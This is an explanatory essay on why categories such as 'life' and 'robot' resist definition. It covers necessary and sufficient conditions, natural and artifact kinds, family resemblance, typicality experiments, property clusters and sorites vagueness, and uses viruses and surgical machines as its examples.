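# Why "Robot" and "Life" Resist Definition, and What Follows for Classifying New Machines

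## Definitions, natural kinds and borderline cases

Almost everyone can apply the categories "life" and "robot", but neither has a generally accepted definition. A virus, for example, carries genes and evolves by natural selection, but it has no metabolism of its own and multiplies only inside a cell whose machinery it takes over. Biologists know in great detail how viruses work, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* notes that they do not agree on whether viruses count as life.

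The other puzzle is whether the machines used in what hospitals call robotic surgery are robots. A surgeon sits at a console, watches the inside of the patient's body through a camera and steers instruments held by three or four hinged mechanical arms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears these machines for sale and calls them "robotically-assisted surgical devices". Yet in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a page of advice for patients and doctors, it writes that such a device is "not actually a robot", because it cannot operate without direct human control. According to The Robot Report's *The FDA approved Intuitive Surgical’s da Vinci surgical system*, those who do call it a robot include the press and a director of Intuitive Surgical, the company behind the da Vinci system. The two sides disagree even though neither is misinformed about the machine.

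Both look like borderline cases, things that competent, well-informed speakers can neither clearly include in a category nor clearly exclude from it.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The traditional way to settle such a case is to define the category and check the case against the definition. A necessary condition is something every member of the category must have. A sufficient condition is something that by itself guarantees membership. Having three sides is necessary for being a triangle; being an equilateral triangle is sufficient for being a triangle, though plainly not necessary. A single condition can be both. Cockneys, on the traditional account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses as an illustration, are all and only the people born within the sound of the Bow Bells in London. More often a definition needs several conditions,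 each of them necessary, which are sufficient only in combination. The general form is:

x is an F if and only if x meets conditions C₁, C₂, … and Cₙ.

The "only if" half makes each condition necessary, and the "if" half makes them jointly sufficient. A single counterexample refutes either half. If an F fails one of the conditions, "only if" is false and the definition is too narrow. If something meets every condition without being an F, "if" is false and the definition is too broad. Plane geometry has no counterexample to the definition of a triangle as a closed plane figure with exactly three straight sides. Removing "closed" would make the definition too broad, because a zigzag of three strokes would qualify, and adding "of equal length" would make it too narrow, because most triangles would be excluded.

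Even simple geometric figures can be easy to define incorrectly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* defines a square as a four-sided regular plane figure, and explains "regular" as having all sides the same length. But a rhombus without right angles also has four equal sides, so by that explanation the definition is too broad. The article's second definition of a square avoids this problem by also requiring right angles.

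Outside mathematics, the stock example is "bachelor". Geeraerts (2006), in *Prototype Theory*, traces its fame to an analysis that Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor published in 1963, in a style that the linguist Charles Fillmore later nicknamed the "checklist theory" of meaning. The shortest checklist is "unmarried male", but male dogs, baby boys and widowers all meet it, and none of them are bachelors. Changing "male" to "man" excludes the dogs and babies, and adding "never married" excludes the widowers. The Pope still qualifies, though it would be odd to call him a bachelor. One could add "free to marry", but every added condition excludes more cases, which makes the "only if" half of the definition more likely to fail. A soldier whose regiment forbids him to marry is not free to marry, but he is still a bachelor.

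Even the condition that looked safest, that a bachelor must be unmarried, has critics. According to *On married bachelors* (2016), a man can be legally married, share no life with his wife, and still be a bachelor. A defender of the definition can reply that "married" has a legal sense and a domestic one, and that this man is unmarried in the domestic sense, which is the one that counts. I think most readers would grant that this reply works only by moving the difficulty from "bachelor" to "married".

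Philosophers disagree about whether "bachelor" has been successfully defined. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "bachelor" and "sister", along with some concepts of logic and mathematics, as nearly the only cases where two and a half thousand years of searching have produced an agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on life uses "bachelor" as the classic example of a failed definition. Critics take the poor record as evidence that most concepts have no definition of this form. Philosophers remain divided over questions as basic as what freedom is, whereas very few physicists reject relativity or quantum mechanics. So the defense that physicists also disagree, and nobody concludes that physics rests on a mistake, is weak.

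Possible counterexamples count against a definition, as actual ones do. Suppose that every animal with a heart has kidneys and every animal with kidneys has a heart. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" would then have the same extension, meaning that they apply to the same set of things, and no actual animal would refute a definition of one by the other. But an animal with a heart and no kidneys is still possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. The stricter standard matters for defining life because some biologists want a definition that would cover organisms not yet discovered.

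### Kinds of definition

A counterexample damages a definition only if its author meant it to have none, and many authors have something else in mind.

A dictionary definition reports how people use a word. According to Philosophy Pages, it is correct as far as it captures that usage. It must also tell the reader enough to understand the word. Two dictionaries can do both equally well in different words.

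A stipulative definition assigns a meaning by decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can find a raimex that is not rational, because the word had no earlier use that the definition could get wrong. Such a definition only needs to be consistent and convenient. There is less freedom to stipulate when a word is already in use. If a zoologist stipulated that swans are white birds with long necks, the definition would include storks and great egrets but exclude Australia's black swans, and other zoologists would ignore it.

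An operational definition is a test that picks out cases well enough for a stated task. Hitchcock (2020) gives the example of a labour-force survey, which needs a question to decide whether a person without paid work counts as unemployed. The question succeeds if interviewers get consistent answers and the totals are good enough for the people who use them, despite a few odd cases. Problems arise because the test can replace the thing it was supposed to detect. Khalidi (2024) explains in *Natural Kinds* that if "intelligence" just means whatever an IQ test measures, the test cannot fail to measure intelligence, so its success is uninformative. To check the test, psychologists need some understanding of intelligence that does not come from the test.

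A theoretical definition states what a thing is by giving necessary and sufficient conditions, so a single possible counterexample refutes it. People who want a theoretical definition usually also want it to explain why members of the category are as they are, which a list of conditions can fail to do even if it has no counterexamples. Much of the dispute over defining life is between theoretical and operational definitions. A critic who presents an organism that doesn't fit may have refuted a theory, or may only have pointed out an exception that users of a working test had already accepted.

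Some definitions keep the central uses of a word and settle the rest by choice, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. In set theory, for example, mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This definition guarantees the one principle they need, that ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ if and only if x = u and y = v. It also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which was never part of the ordinary idea of a pair, but mathematicians accept this because the principle still holds.

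### Natural kinds and artifact kinds

Whether a theoretical definition exists depends partly on the category. In the seventeenth century, John Locke distinguished two senses of the essence of gold. Its nominal essence is the idea that goes with the name, that of a yellow, malleable, fusible body of a certain weight. Its real essence is the constitution of its invisible parts, on which the colour and other properties depend. Locke could only speculate about the real essence, but chemists later found it. Gold is the element with atomic number 79, which means that an atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons in its nucleus.

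That condition is necessary and sufficient. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains, the atomic structure that identifies gold also accounts for its colour and malleability. Anything with that structure is gold, whatever it looks like. A single gold atom therefore counts, although it is neither yellow nor malleable, while pyrite is yellow but is not gold. Gold is the standard example of a natural kind, a group whose members share a nature independent of our naming, so that studying some members teaches us about the rest. For example, a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of gold has learned it for all pure samples. By contrast, Khalidi points out that the group of round green things includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have nothing else in common.

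The chemical elements also have unusually sharp boundaries. Chlorine has 17 protons and argon has 18, and no atom can fall between them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Kinds*, 2008). Many philosophers of science doubt that most natural kinds have necessary and sufficient conditions, so gold may be a misleading model for other kinds.

An artifact kind is a group of made things, sorted by function, design or the maker's intention. Sundials, pendulum clocks and quartz clocks share no material or mechanism, so taking apart a hundred pendulum clocks reveals almost nothing about quartz clocks. The three belong together because people make them to tell the time. But function does not give a tidy definition. A broken clock is still a clock, and the stars are not a clock even though sailors have told the time by them. The maker's intention helps with both cases, but makers' intentions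 change, and new designs follow those changes.

The contrast is less sharp than these examples suggest. Khalidi reports that many philosophers accept artifacts such as the canoe and the hand axe as natural kinds, and he argues that the real opposite of a natural kind is an arbitrary group, whose members share only the property that defines it. By that test, even unmarried men are not an arbitrary group. Although marriage is a convention, unmarried men in many societies differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment.

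People treat some categories as natural kinds without knowing whether they are. They assume that the members share a hidden nature, and that an expert who found it could correct everyone else about what belongs. A natural-kind-like category is one that people treat this way, whether or not it is a natural kind. Psychologists have found this tendency in young children. The members may not actually share a hidden nature. For example, many people think jade is one mineral, but it is two.

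The tendency has limits even for water. Khalidi describes experiments from 1994 in which the psychologist Barbara Malt compared how much H₂O adults believed a liquid contained with whether they called it water. They counted sewer water as water but not tea or saliva, although they believed that tea and saliva were almost entirely H₂O and that sewer water contained much less. Philosophers have long relied on the Twin Earth thought experiment, in which a liquid looks and tastes like water but has a different chemistry. They usually judge that it is not water, but Tobia et al. (2017) note that, on the experimental evidence, people in general do not share this judgement. Whether people call something water can depend on its taste, source and use as well as its chemistry.

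The FDA calls the machine "not actually a robot" because of something anyone in the room can see, which is that the surgeon is sitting at the console. Yet the phrase resembles a remark about fool's gold, as if an inspector had looked inside the machine and found the wrong material.

### Four sources of disagreement

People may disagree about whether a thing belongs to a category because they don't know enough about the thing. If a prospector and a buyer argue over whether a yellow nugget is gold, an assayer can settle the argument by testing it, and they don't have to change what they mean by "gold".

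In other disputes, the word has two meanings. A woman with a history degree is a bachelor of arts, but not a bachelor in the sense of an unmarried man. A jeweller who says that two carvings are both jade and a mineralogist who says that they are different minerals can both be right. The solution is to use a separate word for each meaning, which would still be necessary after any laboratory work on the carvings.

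Borderline cases can remain even when people know the relevant facts and agree on what a word means. Two people can count every hair on a man's head, use "bald" in the same sense, and still not know whether he is bald. This is vagueness, the lack of a sharp cut-off along a scale that matters to a word's use, and it gives rise to the ancient sorites paradox. Some philosophers reply that baldness begins at an exact number of hairs, but nobody knows what it is. If they are right, vagueness is a form of ignorance that counting hairs cannot remove.

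Finally, people may disagree about what a word is for. In *What are the true clusters?*, a paper on how statisticians sort data into groups, Hennig (2018) discusses the sentence "the German Democratic Republic was a democracy". Hennig argues that its truth depends on which features of a political system one treats as essential to democracy, and societies differ on that. Two historians could agree about every election and arrest in East Germany and still disagree about the sentence. The jeweller and the mineralogist would accept separate words for their two meanings, since neither loses anything by it, but the historians would probably refuse, because each thinks "democracy" should mark what matters most about a government and they differ over what that is. To settle their dispute, they would need to argue about what the word is for. Still, Hennig writes that some distinctions seem impossible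 to escape once we face a reality outside our control.

The dispute over whether the surgical machine is a robot is mostly about what the word should mean. The FDA reserves "robot" for machines that can act without direct control, whereas the press seems to require only mechanical arms and a computer. More facts about the machine would not settle this, since the FDA and the manufacturer both know how it works. Autonomy comes in degrees, so "robot" could have a blurred border, but a device that a surgeon steers throughout is near the low end of that scale.

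Viruses are harder to classify. Biologists know a lot about them, but may not know enough about life. If life has an undiscovered nature, as gold did in Locke's day, then discovering it could settle whether viruses share it. If life has no such nature, the dispute is about how we should use the word "life", and no discovery will end it. Researchers disagree about whether life has such a nature, and they often leave their assumption unstated. As a result, two biologists can argue at length about viruses when they actually disagree about what kind of category life is.

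## Cluster categories, whose members need share no single feature

People use some categories without trouble even though they have neither a hidden nature, like gold's, nor an agreed definition, like that of "triangle". Games are the standard example. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein told readers "don't think, but look!" instead of assuming that all games must have something in common because they are all called games.

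### Family resemblance

Wittgenstein observed that as one goes from one group of games to another, some similarities drop out and others appear. Chess players compete, but a person playing patience has no opponent. Most ball games end with a winner and a loser, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has few of the other features. Wittgenstein called these similarities family resemblances because relatives resemble each other in the same overlapping way. Some share a build, while others share an eye colour or a way of walking.

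Wittgenstein thought the word "number" had grown as people applied it to new things that resembled things already called numbers. He compared this to spinning a thread by twisting fibre on fibre. The thread's strength comes from the overlap of the fibres, so no single fibre has to run its whole length.

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) write the pattern as AB, BC, CD, DE, where each letter stands for a feature. Each item shares a feature with the next, but the first and last share none. Such a chain has no natural end. Games share amusement with films and competition with wars, so if one shared feature were enough for membership, the category would soon include almost everything. A usable cluster category requires no single feature, but it needs a set of features and some standard for how many of them a member must have.

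### Four features out of six

Suppose that six features are relevant to a category, and that the rule for membership is:

x is an F if and only if x has at least four of the six features.

Each of the six features is either present or absent, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. The 22 combinations with at least four features are members (15 have exactly four, 6 have exactly five, and 1 has all six). No feature is necessary, because each is missing from six members. But every feature counts in favour of membership, since 16 of the 32 combinations that have it are members, compared with only 6 of the 32 that lack it.

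Any two members share at least two of the six features, because each lacks at most two and so together they lack at most four. Three members may have no feature in common. If A has features 1, 2, 3 and 4, B has 1, 2, 5 and 6, and C has 3, 4, 5 and 6, then each pair shares two features, but no feature belongs to all three.

One could test the rule on games by listing six features: rules, an opponent, winning and losing, skill, luck and amusement. Backgammon has all six, chess lacks only luck, and patience lacks only an opponent, so all three qualify. But the rule wrongly excludes ring-a-ring-a-roses, which has only amusement and, arguably, rules, well short of the required four. It also wrongly includes lawsuits, which lack only amusement. A better list might avoid both mistakes, but someone would still have to choose which features to include.

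### Whether a cluster rule is a definition

The four-of-six rule has the "if and only if" form of a theoretical definition, since having at least four of the features is both necessary and sufficient for being an F. One can also write the condition without counting, as a long disjunction: x has features 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 1, 2, 3 and 5, and so on through all fifteen groups of four. A defender of definitions can therefore say that cluster categories do have necessary and sufficient conditions, and that philosophers missed them because they were looking for a short list joined by "and".

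Wittgenstein expected the objection that the things we call numbers do have something in common, namely the disjunction of all their common properties. He replied, "Now you are only playing with words." He added that one might as well say that something runs through a whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres.

The objection is right that a category can have necessary and sufficient conditions even if its members share no single feature. The four-of-six rule classifies all 64 combinations of features, which is as much as anyone could ask of a definition, so the reply to the objection is too hasty in this case.

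The way people use a word like "game" does not fix the list of features, their weights or the threshold, and small changes to these greatly affect how many combinations qualify. With six features and a threshold of three, 42 of the 64 possible combinations are members, and two members may share no features. With a threshold of five, only 7 are members. If one feature counts double and the threshold is four points, there are 32. With a seventh feature, all features weighted equally and a threshold of four, half of the 128 possible combinations are members. All these rules count backgammon as a game, so people can agree that it is one without having to choose between the rules.

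Wittgenstein similarly argued that one can draw a boundary around "game" for a special purpose, but that nobody has drawn one so far, and that this never troubled anyone who used the word. People could also measure in paces before someone fixed the pace at 75 centimetres. On this view, the disjunctive rule is a proposal for how to use the word from now on rather than a definition that speakers already had.

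A defender of definitions could answer that speakers may follow a rule they cannot state, as they do with much of grammar. This is partly an empirical question, because if people who know the relevant facts all follow the same exact rule, they should usually agree about what belongs in the category.

### Experiments on typicality

Rosch and Mervis first asked what features the members of everyday categories share. They chose 20 items for each of six common categories, from obvious members to doubtful ones. The furniture items, for example, ranged from chairs and sofas to vases and telephones. Each of 400 psychology students received the names of six items, one per category, and had 90 seconds to list the attributes of each, so 20 students described every item. Two judges then deleted clearly false attributes. If an attribute listed for one item was obviously true of another, the judges credited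 it to both.

Rosch and Mervis scored each attribute from 1 to 20 by how many of the category's items had it. An item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores. They compared this sum with earlier ratings of typicality, in which other people had judged how well each item fitted their idea of the category.

| Category | Correlation of family resemblance with typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
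|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

Four of the categories had one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Three of those four attributes were little use for a definition because they also applied to many things outside the category, as "you eat it" applies to bread as well as to every fruit.

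The participants felt sure that the members of each category had many attributes in common, even when they could not think of one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggested that people who hear "vehicle" think of the best examples, such as cars, trucks, buses, motorcycles and trains. These do have a lot in common, and it is easy to assume that rafts and elevators share the same attributes.

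The lack of common attributes may be partly due to the method. Students had 90 seconds to write down what occurred to them, and Laurence and Margolis (1999) point out in *Concepts and Cognitive Science* that nobody lists "is an object" for a bird, probably because it is too obvious. The choice of items also matters, since Rosch and Mervis included telephones as furniture and words as weapons. If telephones are not furniture, we would expect them to have little in common with sofas.

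The link between family resemblance and typicality is better supported. Rosch and Mervis found it again with pictures of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.94. All members of these narrower categories had many more attributes in common, so the link does not depend on a lack of common features. Rosch and Mervis also invented categories of letter strings to control how much the members overlapped. People learned strings more easily and rated them as more typical when they overlapped more with others in their category.

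McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested whether people agree about category membership. They gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the item belonged. The same students judged all the pairs again some weeks later, and another 24 students rated typicality. The 30 students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about clear members of a category, such as chairs for furniture, and clear non-members, such as cucumbers. They disagreed with each other about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers.

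McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that everyday categories have no clear boundaries. The students' disagreements and changes of mind would not prove this alone, because people guessing whether a large number is prime would also disagree and change their minds, although there is a correct answer. But the students presumably knew what bookends are, and it is hard to name a fact that would have helped them decide whether bookends are furniture. They were also considerably more consistent with themselves than with each other, which suggests that part of the disagreement came from lasting differences in how they used the words. Even if each student had an exact rule for "furniture", the rules probably differed.

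### Typical odd numbers

Many psychologists went further and treated typicality as evidence against definitions. They reasoned that everything that meets a definition should be an equally good member of the category, so a category with better and worse members has no definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this inference on categories that do have definitions. They used "odd number", "even number", "female" and "plane geometry figure", along with four categories from the earlier research: sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable.

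In the first experiment, people rated how good an example each item was of its category. In all eight categories, they rated some members better examples than others. Laurence and Margolis report, for instance, that people rated 8 a better even number than 34. In the second experiment, people were faster to confirm that an item belonged to its category when it was a better example, whether or not the category had a definition. In the third, Armstrong and her colleagues asked new participants whether membership was a matter of degree. The participants judged "odd number" and the other defined categories to be all-or-none, but then still rated some members of those categories better examples than others.

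An odd number is a whole number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2. The numbers 7 and 447 meet this condition equally well, and a person can know that while feeling that 7 is the better example. The argument from typicality depends on the premise that a category has no definition if some members seem more typical than others, and "odd number" is a counterexample. A weaker version, on which such differences only make a definition less likely, is little better. All four defined categories produced the same pattern as fruit and vegetables, so a psychologist who finds the pattern in a new category learns almost nothing about whether it has a definition.

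This does not mean that "fruit" has a definition, but the evidence against one has to come from elsewhere, such as failed attempts to write one and disagreement over items like bookends. Many participants did regard "fruit" as all-or-none, but people can believe that a category has an exact border without being able to say where it is.

Armstrong and her colleagues suggested that a concept can have two parts, a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for recognising members quickly. For example, a grandmother is the mother of a parent, but people recognise a typical one by white hair, a rocking chair and home-made cookies. A 45-year-old rock singer whose daughter has just had a baby has none of these but is still a grandmother. Laurence and Margolis draw a milder conclusion. They think typicality may still show that people store a summary of a category's usual features, as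 long as nobody infers from this that membership comes in degrees.

### Prototypes and exemplars

Psychologists call such a summary a prototype. According to prototype theory, people recognise a bird by comparing it with a stored set of features that birds tend to have, and accept it if it is similar enough. Laurence and Margolis illustrate one way to measure similarity, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed:

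similarity = a × (shared features) − b × (features only the category has) − c × (features only the item has)

The constants a, b and c set how much each part counts, and each feature can also have its own weight. Laurence and Margolis set all of these to 1 and use six features for birds: flying, singing, laying eggs, being small, nesting in trees and eating insects. A robin has all six and scores 6. They count only laying eggs for a chicken, which leaves five features missing, so it scores 1 − 5 = −4.

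Chickens are birds, so the threshold must be at −4 or lower. But a bat that flies, is small and eats insects scores 3 − 3 = 0 on the same six features, so any threshold that includes chickens also includes such bats. Adding feathers and beaks, or giving them more weight, would make the score track birds much better. As with games, how well the rule works depends on which features are chosen.

In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) used McCloskey and Glucksberg's data to test whether people's decisions about categories follow similarity. For 482 of their items, he measured how well an item's typicality predicted the share of students who put it in the category. After he corrected for differences between the categories, typicality accounted for about 86% of the variation in that share. The correlation between predicted and observed shares was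 still 0.85 among the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of the students had accepted, a range that excludes easy items such as a bee as a bird.

The prediction was badly wrong for 36 items. Fewer students accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish than typicality predicted, and more accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit. Hampton suspected that people rely more on appearance when they rate typicality, and more on what they know about a thing's underlying nature when they decide what it is. This would fit the idea that a concept has a core as well as a recognition procedure, but it would also fit a single prototype whose features have different weights in different tasks.

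But people do not always classify an animal by its origins. In an earlier experiment, Hampton described an animal whose parents were zebras but which, because of a special diet, had grown up to look and behave like a horse. Only a third of the participants said it was a zebra. The psychologist Lance Rips described a bird-like creature that hazardous chemicals had turned into something like an insect. His participants, by contrast, judged it more likely to be a bird, though more similar to an insect. The stories differ in several ways, and Hampton doubts that such strange cases reveal much about how people classify familiar things.

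Exemplar theory holds that people classify a new object by comparing it with remembered members of a category rather than with a summary of the category. They decide whether something is furniture, for example, by comparing it with the chairs, tables and lamps they already know. *Exemplars and prototypes in natural language concepts* (2008) fitted an exemplar model and a prototype model to typicality ratings for twelve everyday concepts, and the exemplar model did better on both average and individual ratings. The choice between the two theories matters little for the question of definitions, because both explain how people could sort things by similarity without knowing any necessary and sufficient conditions, and neither shows that no such conditions exist.

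A category based on similarity can also appear to have a definition. Hampton notes that if certain features almost always occur together, there will be no borderline cases, and a short list of those features may pick out every member. "Feathered biped" works well for birds because few feathered animals have four legs. One of Rosch's two principles of categorization is that features in the world people perceive do not combine arbitrarily. This principle does not explain why some features occur together and others do not.

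### Homeostatic property clusters

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that some categories are homeostatic property clusters, which are sets of features that occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. The word "homeostatic" comes from physiology, where it describes processes that return the body to a stable state after a disturbance, such as the regulation of body temperature. Many philosophers of biology have adopted Boyd's account, and biological species are its main example.

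The account starts from the observation that certain features tend to occur together. Mallards, for instance, have webbed feet, a broad bill and waterproof feathers, and most adult males have a green head in the breeding season. Biologists could list hundreds more, from anatomy to courtship.

Mallards share a cluster of features partly because they mate mainly with other mallards, so genes spread through the population and chicks inherit them from parents who already had most of the cluster. Hennig notes that lasting genetic exchange within a species produces a recognisable kind of similarity among its members. The genes then act through much the same process of development in every egg. Selection also helps, because one feature can make another more useful. A bird that feeds on the water gains more from waterproof feathers than one that feeds in a hedge.

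Finally, the mechanism explains why biologists can learn about a species from a sample. If a drug poisons twenty mallards, a vet has good reason not to give it to another, because the same processes probably gave that bird a similar liver. For Boyd, a group is a natural kind partly because it helps us explain and predict things in this way, and its members need not have an identical inner structure, as gold atoms do.

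We should expect this mechanism to produce exceptions. Inheritance shuffles genes, mutations change them, and accidents happen inside and outside the egg. A white mallard with one foot lacks some of the usual features, but it still counts as a mallard on this account because it came from mallard parents. Females do not have green heads and ducklings cannot fly, but the same pattern of inheritance and development produces both sexes and every age.

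The mechanism can also exclude things that look like members. A hoverfly has a wasp's yellow and black stripes, but it is a fly because its ancestors were flies, however many of a wasp's visible features it has. This is where Boyd's account differs most from the four-of-six rule, which requires someone to choose the features and the threshold. With a homeostatic cluster, biologists can discover that a feature matters more than anyone thought, or that a striking feature hardly matters.

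The cluster can also change. If mallards evolve smaller bills over thousands of generations, the typical features of the species will change, but the same lineage will still connect its members. Because new species usually separate gradually, Boyd's account also allows for organisms that do not clearly belong to one species or the other. Some philosophers have proposed that life itself is a cluster of this kind.

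### Clusters without a known mechanism

An account that relies on a mechanism must specify where the mechanism begins and ends. Mallards interbreed with American black ducks, so gene exchange does not stop at the border of the species. Hennig also points out that populations living far apart may hardly interbreed, and may be less similar than one would expect, but biologists count them as one species because they could interbreed. Someone has to decide how much gene exchange is enough, which looks much like choosing a threshold. Even Carl Craver, a leading defender of explanation by mechanisms, accepts that human conventions help settle what counts as one mechanism.

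The philosopher Matthew Slater adds a problem about when mechanisms count as the same. Biologists group cells into types, and the features of each cell depend on machinery inside that cell. Two liver cells therefore have separate mechanisms of the same kind. But if kinds of mechanism are also homeostatic clusters, something must explain what keeps the features of each kind together, and this could lead to a regress.

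A supporter of Boyd can accept part of this and still hold that a mechanism without exact limits can keep features together, just as a storm without an exact edge can bring down trees. The regress might also stop at physical or chemical kinds that do have definitions. But the supporter cannot claim that pointing to a mechanism removes human choice from drawing borders, since the same choice can return when someone asks how far the mechanism extends.

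Other critics argue that some good scientific kinds have no such mechanism. All electrons have the same mass and charge, and physicists rely on this, although they know of no process that holds the two properties together. The philosophers Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon add cases from biology. Microbiologists sort some bacteria into species using methods meant to produce stable groups, regardless of causes, and geneticists classify some genes by function, although different mechanisms can perform the same function. Boyd's supporters reply that he never meant to cover every kind. That is a fair defense, but it means that lacking a mechanism doesn't show a category is unnatural.

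Slater's alternative keeps the cluster but replaces the requirement of a mechanism with a requirement of stability. A cluster is stable if, for many smaller groups of its features, anything that has the features in the group probably has the rest too. This connection must also be robust, meaning that it would still hold if various other circumstances were different. A mechanism may explain the stability, but the kind does not depend on anyone finding one, or on one existing.

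In a stable cluster, having four of the six features would make the other two probable. If all 64 combinations were equally common, an object with four features would still count as a member, but each of the other two would have an even chance of being present, and the chance that it had both would be one in four. The robustness requirement rules out coincidences. Every red pen in a drawer may happen to be dry, but that connection would have failed if the owner had bought a new red pen yesterday.

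Slater's account covers electrons and bacteria more easily than Boyd's, but it explains less. Applied to mallards, it describes their features as reliably occurring together, but it doesn't explain why they do, as Boyd wanted to. It also leaves open how stable a cluster must be, and under which changes of circumstance. Slater allows the answer to vary between sciences, since researchers in one field may care about conditions that those in another never meet.

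"Game" is a cluster category, but it does badly by either standard. No single process keeps the features of games together, and we can infer little about whether a pastime involves luck or an opponent from knowing that it has rules and takes skill. Studying one game may also reveal little about another, as someone who has studied chess for years has learned almost nothing about ring-a-ring-a-roses.

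## Vagueness and open texture

The four-of-six rule treats each feature as either present or absent, but many come in degrees, including the independence from an operator that the FDA requires of a robot. An ancient argument seems to show that no distinction can rest on such features.

### The sorites argument

Imagine a machine that performs an operation made up of 1,000 small movements. At stage 0 it makes all of them by itself. Engineers then modify it so that a surgeon steers one of the movements, then two, and so on, until at stage 1,000 the surgeon steers them all. In the FDA's sense of the word, the machine starts as a robot and ends as something else. But it is hard to believe that one movement in a thousand could make the difference, and this leads to trouble:

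1. At stage 0, the machine is a robot.
2. For every n from 0 to 999, if the machine is a robot at stage n, then it is a robot at stage n + 1.
3. Therefore, at stage 1,000, the machine is a robot.

Premise 2 stands for 1,000 conditionals, from "if it is a robot at stage 0, then it is a robot at stage 1" to "if it is a robot at stage 999, then it is a robot at stage 1,000". The argument also works backwards. If the machine is not a robot at stage 1,000, and restoring one movement never turns a non-robot into a robot, then it was not a robot at stage 0.

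The original sorites paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC, was about how many grains make a heap, and "sorites" comes from the Greek word for heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument needs a scale that matters to the word's use, very small steps along it, and a word that applies at one end but not the other. If "robot" only required mechanical arms and a computer, as the press seems to assume, the machine would be a robot at every stage and there would be no paradox.

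Premise 2 looks like the one to reject. The logician George Boolos pointed out that a premise of this kind directly implies something absurd. Here, it implies that if the machine is a robot at stage 0, it is a robot at stage 1,000. But if premise 1 is true and the conclusion is false, standard logic requires a last stage at which the machine is a robot, after which one more steered movement makes it stop being one. This seems as hard to accept as premise 2.

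### Three ways to reject the second premise

Epistemicists accept that there is a last stage at which the machine is a robot. They hold that premise 2 is false because vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover. Suppose the last stage is 412. Someone who calls the machine a robot at stage 412 is right, but would almost certainly have said the same at stage 413 and been wrong. The epistemicist Timothy Williamson argues that such a person is right by luck and so does not know that the machine is a robot. He thinks that people's dispositions to use a word collectively determine its boundary, although nobody could know all those dispositions or how they determine it.

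Epistemicism is attractive because it requires no change to logic, since every statement is still either true or false. Its main drawback is that it is very hard to believe, and even epistemicists grant that it is counterintuitive. People apply "robot" to factory arms, toys and characters in films, and it would be remarkable if such loose usage fixed the boundary at exactly 412 steered movements.

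Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine (1975), think that our use of a word leaves its boundary undecided. Suppose our use of "robot" settles only that the machine is a robot up to stage 300 and is not one from stage 600 onwards. We could then make the word exact by choosing any stage from 300 to 599 as the last at which the machine is a robot, which gives 300 permissible sharpenings. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "The machine is a robot at stage 200" is therefore true, while "The machine is a robot at stage 450" is neither, because it is true on 150 sharpenings and false on the other 150.

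Premise 2 is false on this theory, because every sharpening has a last stage. Yet none of the 1,000 conditionals is false. The one from stage 450 to stage 451, for example, fails only on the sharpening that makes 450 the last stage, and holds on the other 299.

The main drawback of this view is that a general claim can be true without any example that makes it true. It is true that there is a last stage at which the machine is a robot, but it is not true of any particular stage that it is the last. Similarly, before a raffle it is certain that some ticket will win, but it is not certain that any particular ticket will. The comparison makes the idea less strange, but a draw eventually settles which ticket wins, and nothing similar settles which stage is the last one at which the word "robot" applies.

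Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Suppose that "the machine is a robot" has a truth value of 1 − n/1,000 at stage n, so that it is 0.55 true at stage 450. Under a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional falls short of complete truth by the amount of truth lost between its "if" part and its "then" part. Each of the 1,000 conditionals is therefore 0.999 true. That would explain why premise 2 is tempting, since it is very nearly true, and why relying on it leads to a false conclusion, since a loss of 0.001 repeated 1,000 times takes us from complete truth to complete falsehood.

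The main problem is that someone has to explain what the numbers mean and why the value at stage 450 is 0.55 rather than 0.6. The value could be the share of speakers who would call the machine a robot. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* credits the mathematician Émile Borel with a similar proposal in 1907, although he described it in terms of probability. But the share of people who would say something is not a measure of how true it is. A single number may also be too simple. If one machine chooses where to cut but needs a surgeon for every stitch, and another stitches on its own but needs a surgeon to choose where to cut, there may be no answer to which is more of a robot.

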